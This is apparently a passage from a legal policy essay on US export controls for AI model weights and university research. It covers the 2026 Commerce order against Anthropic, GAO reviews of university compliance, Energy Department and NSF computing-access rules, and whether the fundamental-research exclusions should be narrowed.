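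The June 2026 order against Anthropic had almost none of these protections. ECRA does contain one limit that bears on speech. The U.S. Code forbids the Commerce Secretary to use section 4817(b), on emerging technologies, to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" from sanctions. Secretary Howard Lutnick cited section 4817(b) in the order. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as missing from the EAR, but the cross-reference applies it to at least one of the two authorities behind the order. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. No court decided the point, and the protection has exceptions for some security controls, so it may not have helped.

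### How well do universities comply?

US universities had more than 1.2 million foreign students in 2018, according to GAO. In May 2020, GAO published a review of universities' export control compliance, for which it visited nine universities and compared their practices with the government's guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *Export Control Compliance at University* (2020) notes that most had robust practices in four areas. GAO found gaps at some in risk assessment, staff training, internal audits and written manuals. It partly blamed the State and Commerce Departments, whose guidance did not address the issues most relevant to universities.

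The Association of University Export Control Officers replied that GAO had understated the work involved, and that its study had left out the Energy Department's rules on nuclear technology and the Treasury's sanctions, which the same officers must also apply (Export Compliance Daily, 2020). The complaint is fair, and it suggests that a new control on model weights would add work for offices that are already busy.

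Nine universities are too few to represent the whole sector, and good procedures do not show that nobody broke the rules. FAS's *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) noted that GAO's earlier review, in 2006, identified no violations. But that review examined how the government oversaw universities, so it probably would not have found many violations even if they existed. In 2022 GAO reported that agencies had made only limited efforts to assess which universities were at risk of unauthorised deemed exports. It made eight recommendations to Commerce, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and all three agreed with them.

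In one serious violation, John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to controlled data from an Air Force project on drones. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. The exclusion for fundamental research did not protect him because the case fell under the arms-export rules and a military contract restricted the data. His case is more like lending someone closed model weights than ordinary academic work.

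### Foreign researchers and public computers

Access to publicly funded computers depends mainly on who runs them. The Energy Department owns several of the country's fastest machines. Its Order 142.3B, adopted in 2021, requires its laboratories to review foreign nationals before giving them access to nonpublic sites, information or equipment, including remote access. Unlike the EAR, the order counts green-card holders as foreign nationals. Nationals of countries that the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, need higher-level approval.

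The National Science Foundation's pilot of the National AI Research Resource gives academics computing power and models. When it opened in January 2024, it invited proposals from researchers at US institutions and had no general citizenship requirement. But some of the computers belonged to Energy Department laboratories, whose access rules still applied.

The Chinese and Iranian students in the example could therefore both be eligible for the same public project but, depending on the machine, wait for different approvals or fail to get one. Neither would need a deemed export licence just to run jobs. If a laboratory refused the Iranian student, the university would have to consider whether the group had accepted a national security restriction on its research. The university could reduce this doubt by getting written confirmation that the laboratory's rules govern only access to the machine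 and that the group remains free to publish.

The Energy Department and the NSF have in effect each adopted a different option from 1985. The Energy Department screens individual users. The NSF once tried to ban some nationalities by contract, but now relies mostly on the researcher's institution.

### Should the government narrow the exclusions?

Universities can defend openness on practical grounds as well as on principle. Foreign students do a large share of the work in American AI laboratories, and a group that had to keep them from seeing their colleagues' results could hardly function. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims about its models and find flaws. Restricting access to results that will soon be public achieves little, because a foreign government can read the paper a few months later.

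Learning of a result a few months early is useful in a field that moves as fast as AI. A student who passes on a new training method in January could help a rival lab that would otherwise have learned of it in June. There is also more to learn at universities than in 1985, because they now receive models and funding from frontier AI companies. Other countries' systems for vetting foreign academics, such as Britain's, show that a government can screen people in sensitive fields without licensing every release.

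On balance, the case for narrowing § 734.8 is weak. Doing so would gain a delay but burden thousands of projects that hold nothing secret. The exclusion already lets BIS control the most valuable items as it chooses, since a company's closed weights are an input to research and not a result of it. BIS could list those weights without changing § 734.8, and universities could do much of their work with the models through an interface.

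The security case against § 734.7 is stronger for a small number of models. If a model can reliably break into well-defended networks, publishing its weights would give them to every foreign intelligence service at once, and the government could not take them back later. If the government wants to prevent that, it needs a test of what the model can do before release, with a deadline and review by a judge. Restricting which of the developer's staff may see the weights would not help, because the developer plans to publish them anyway.
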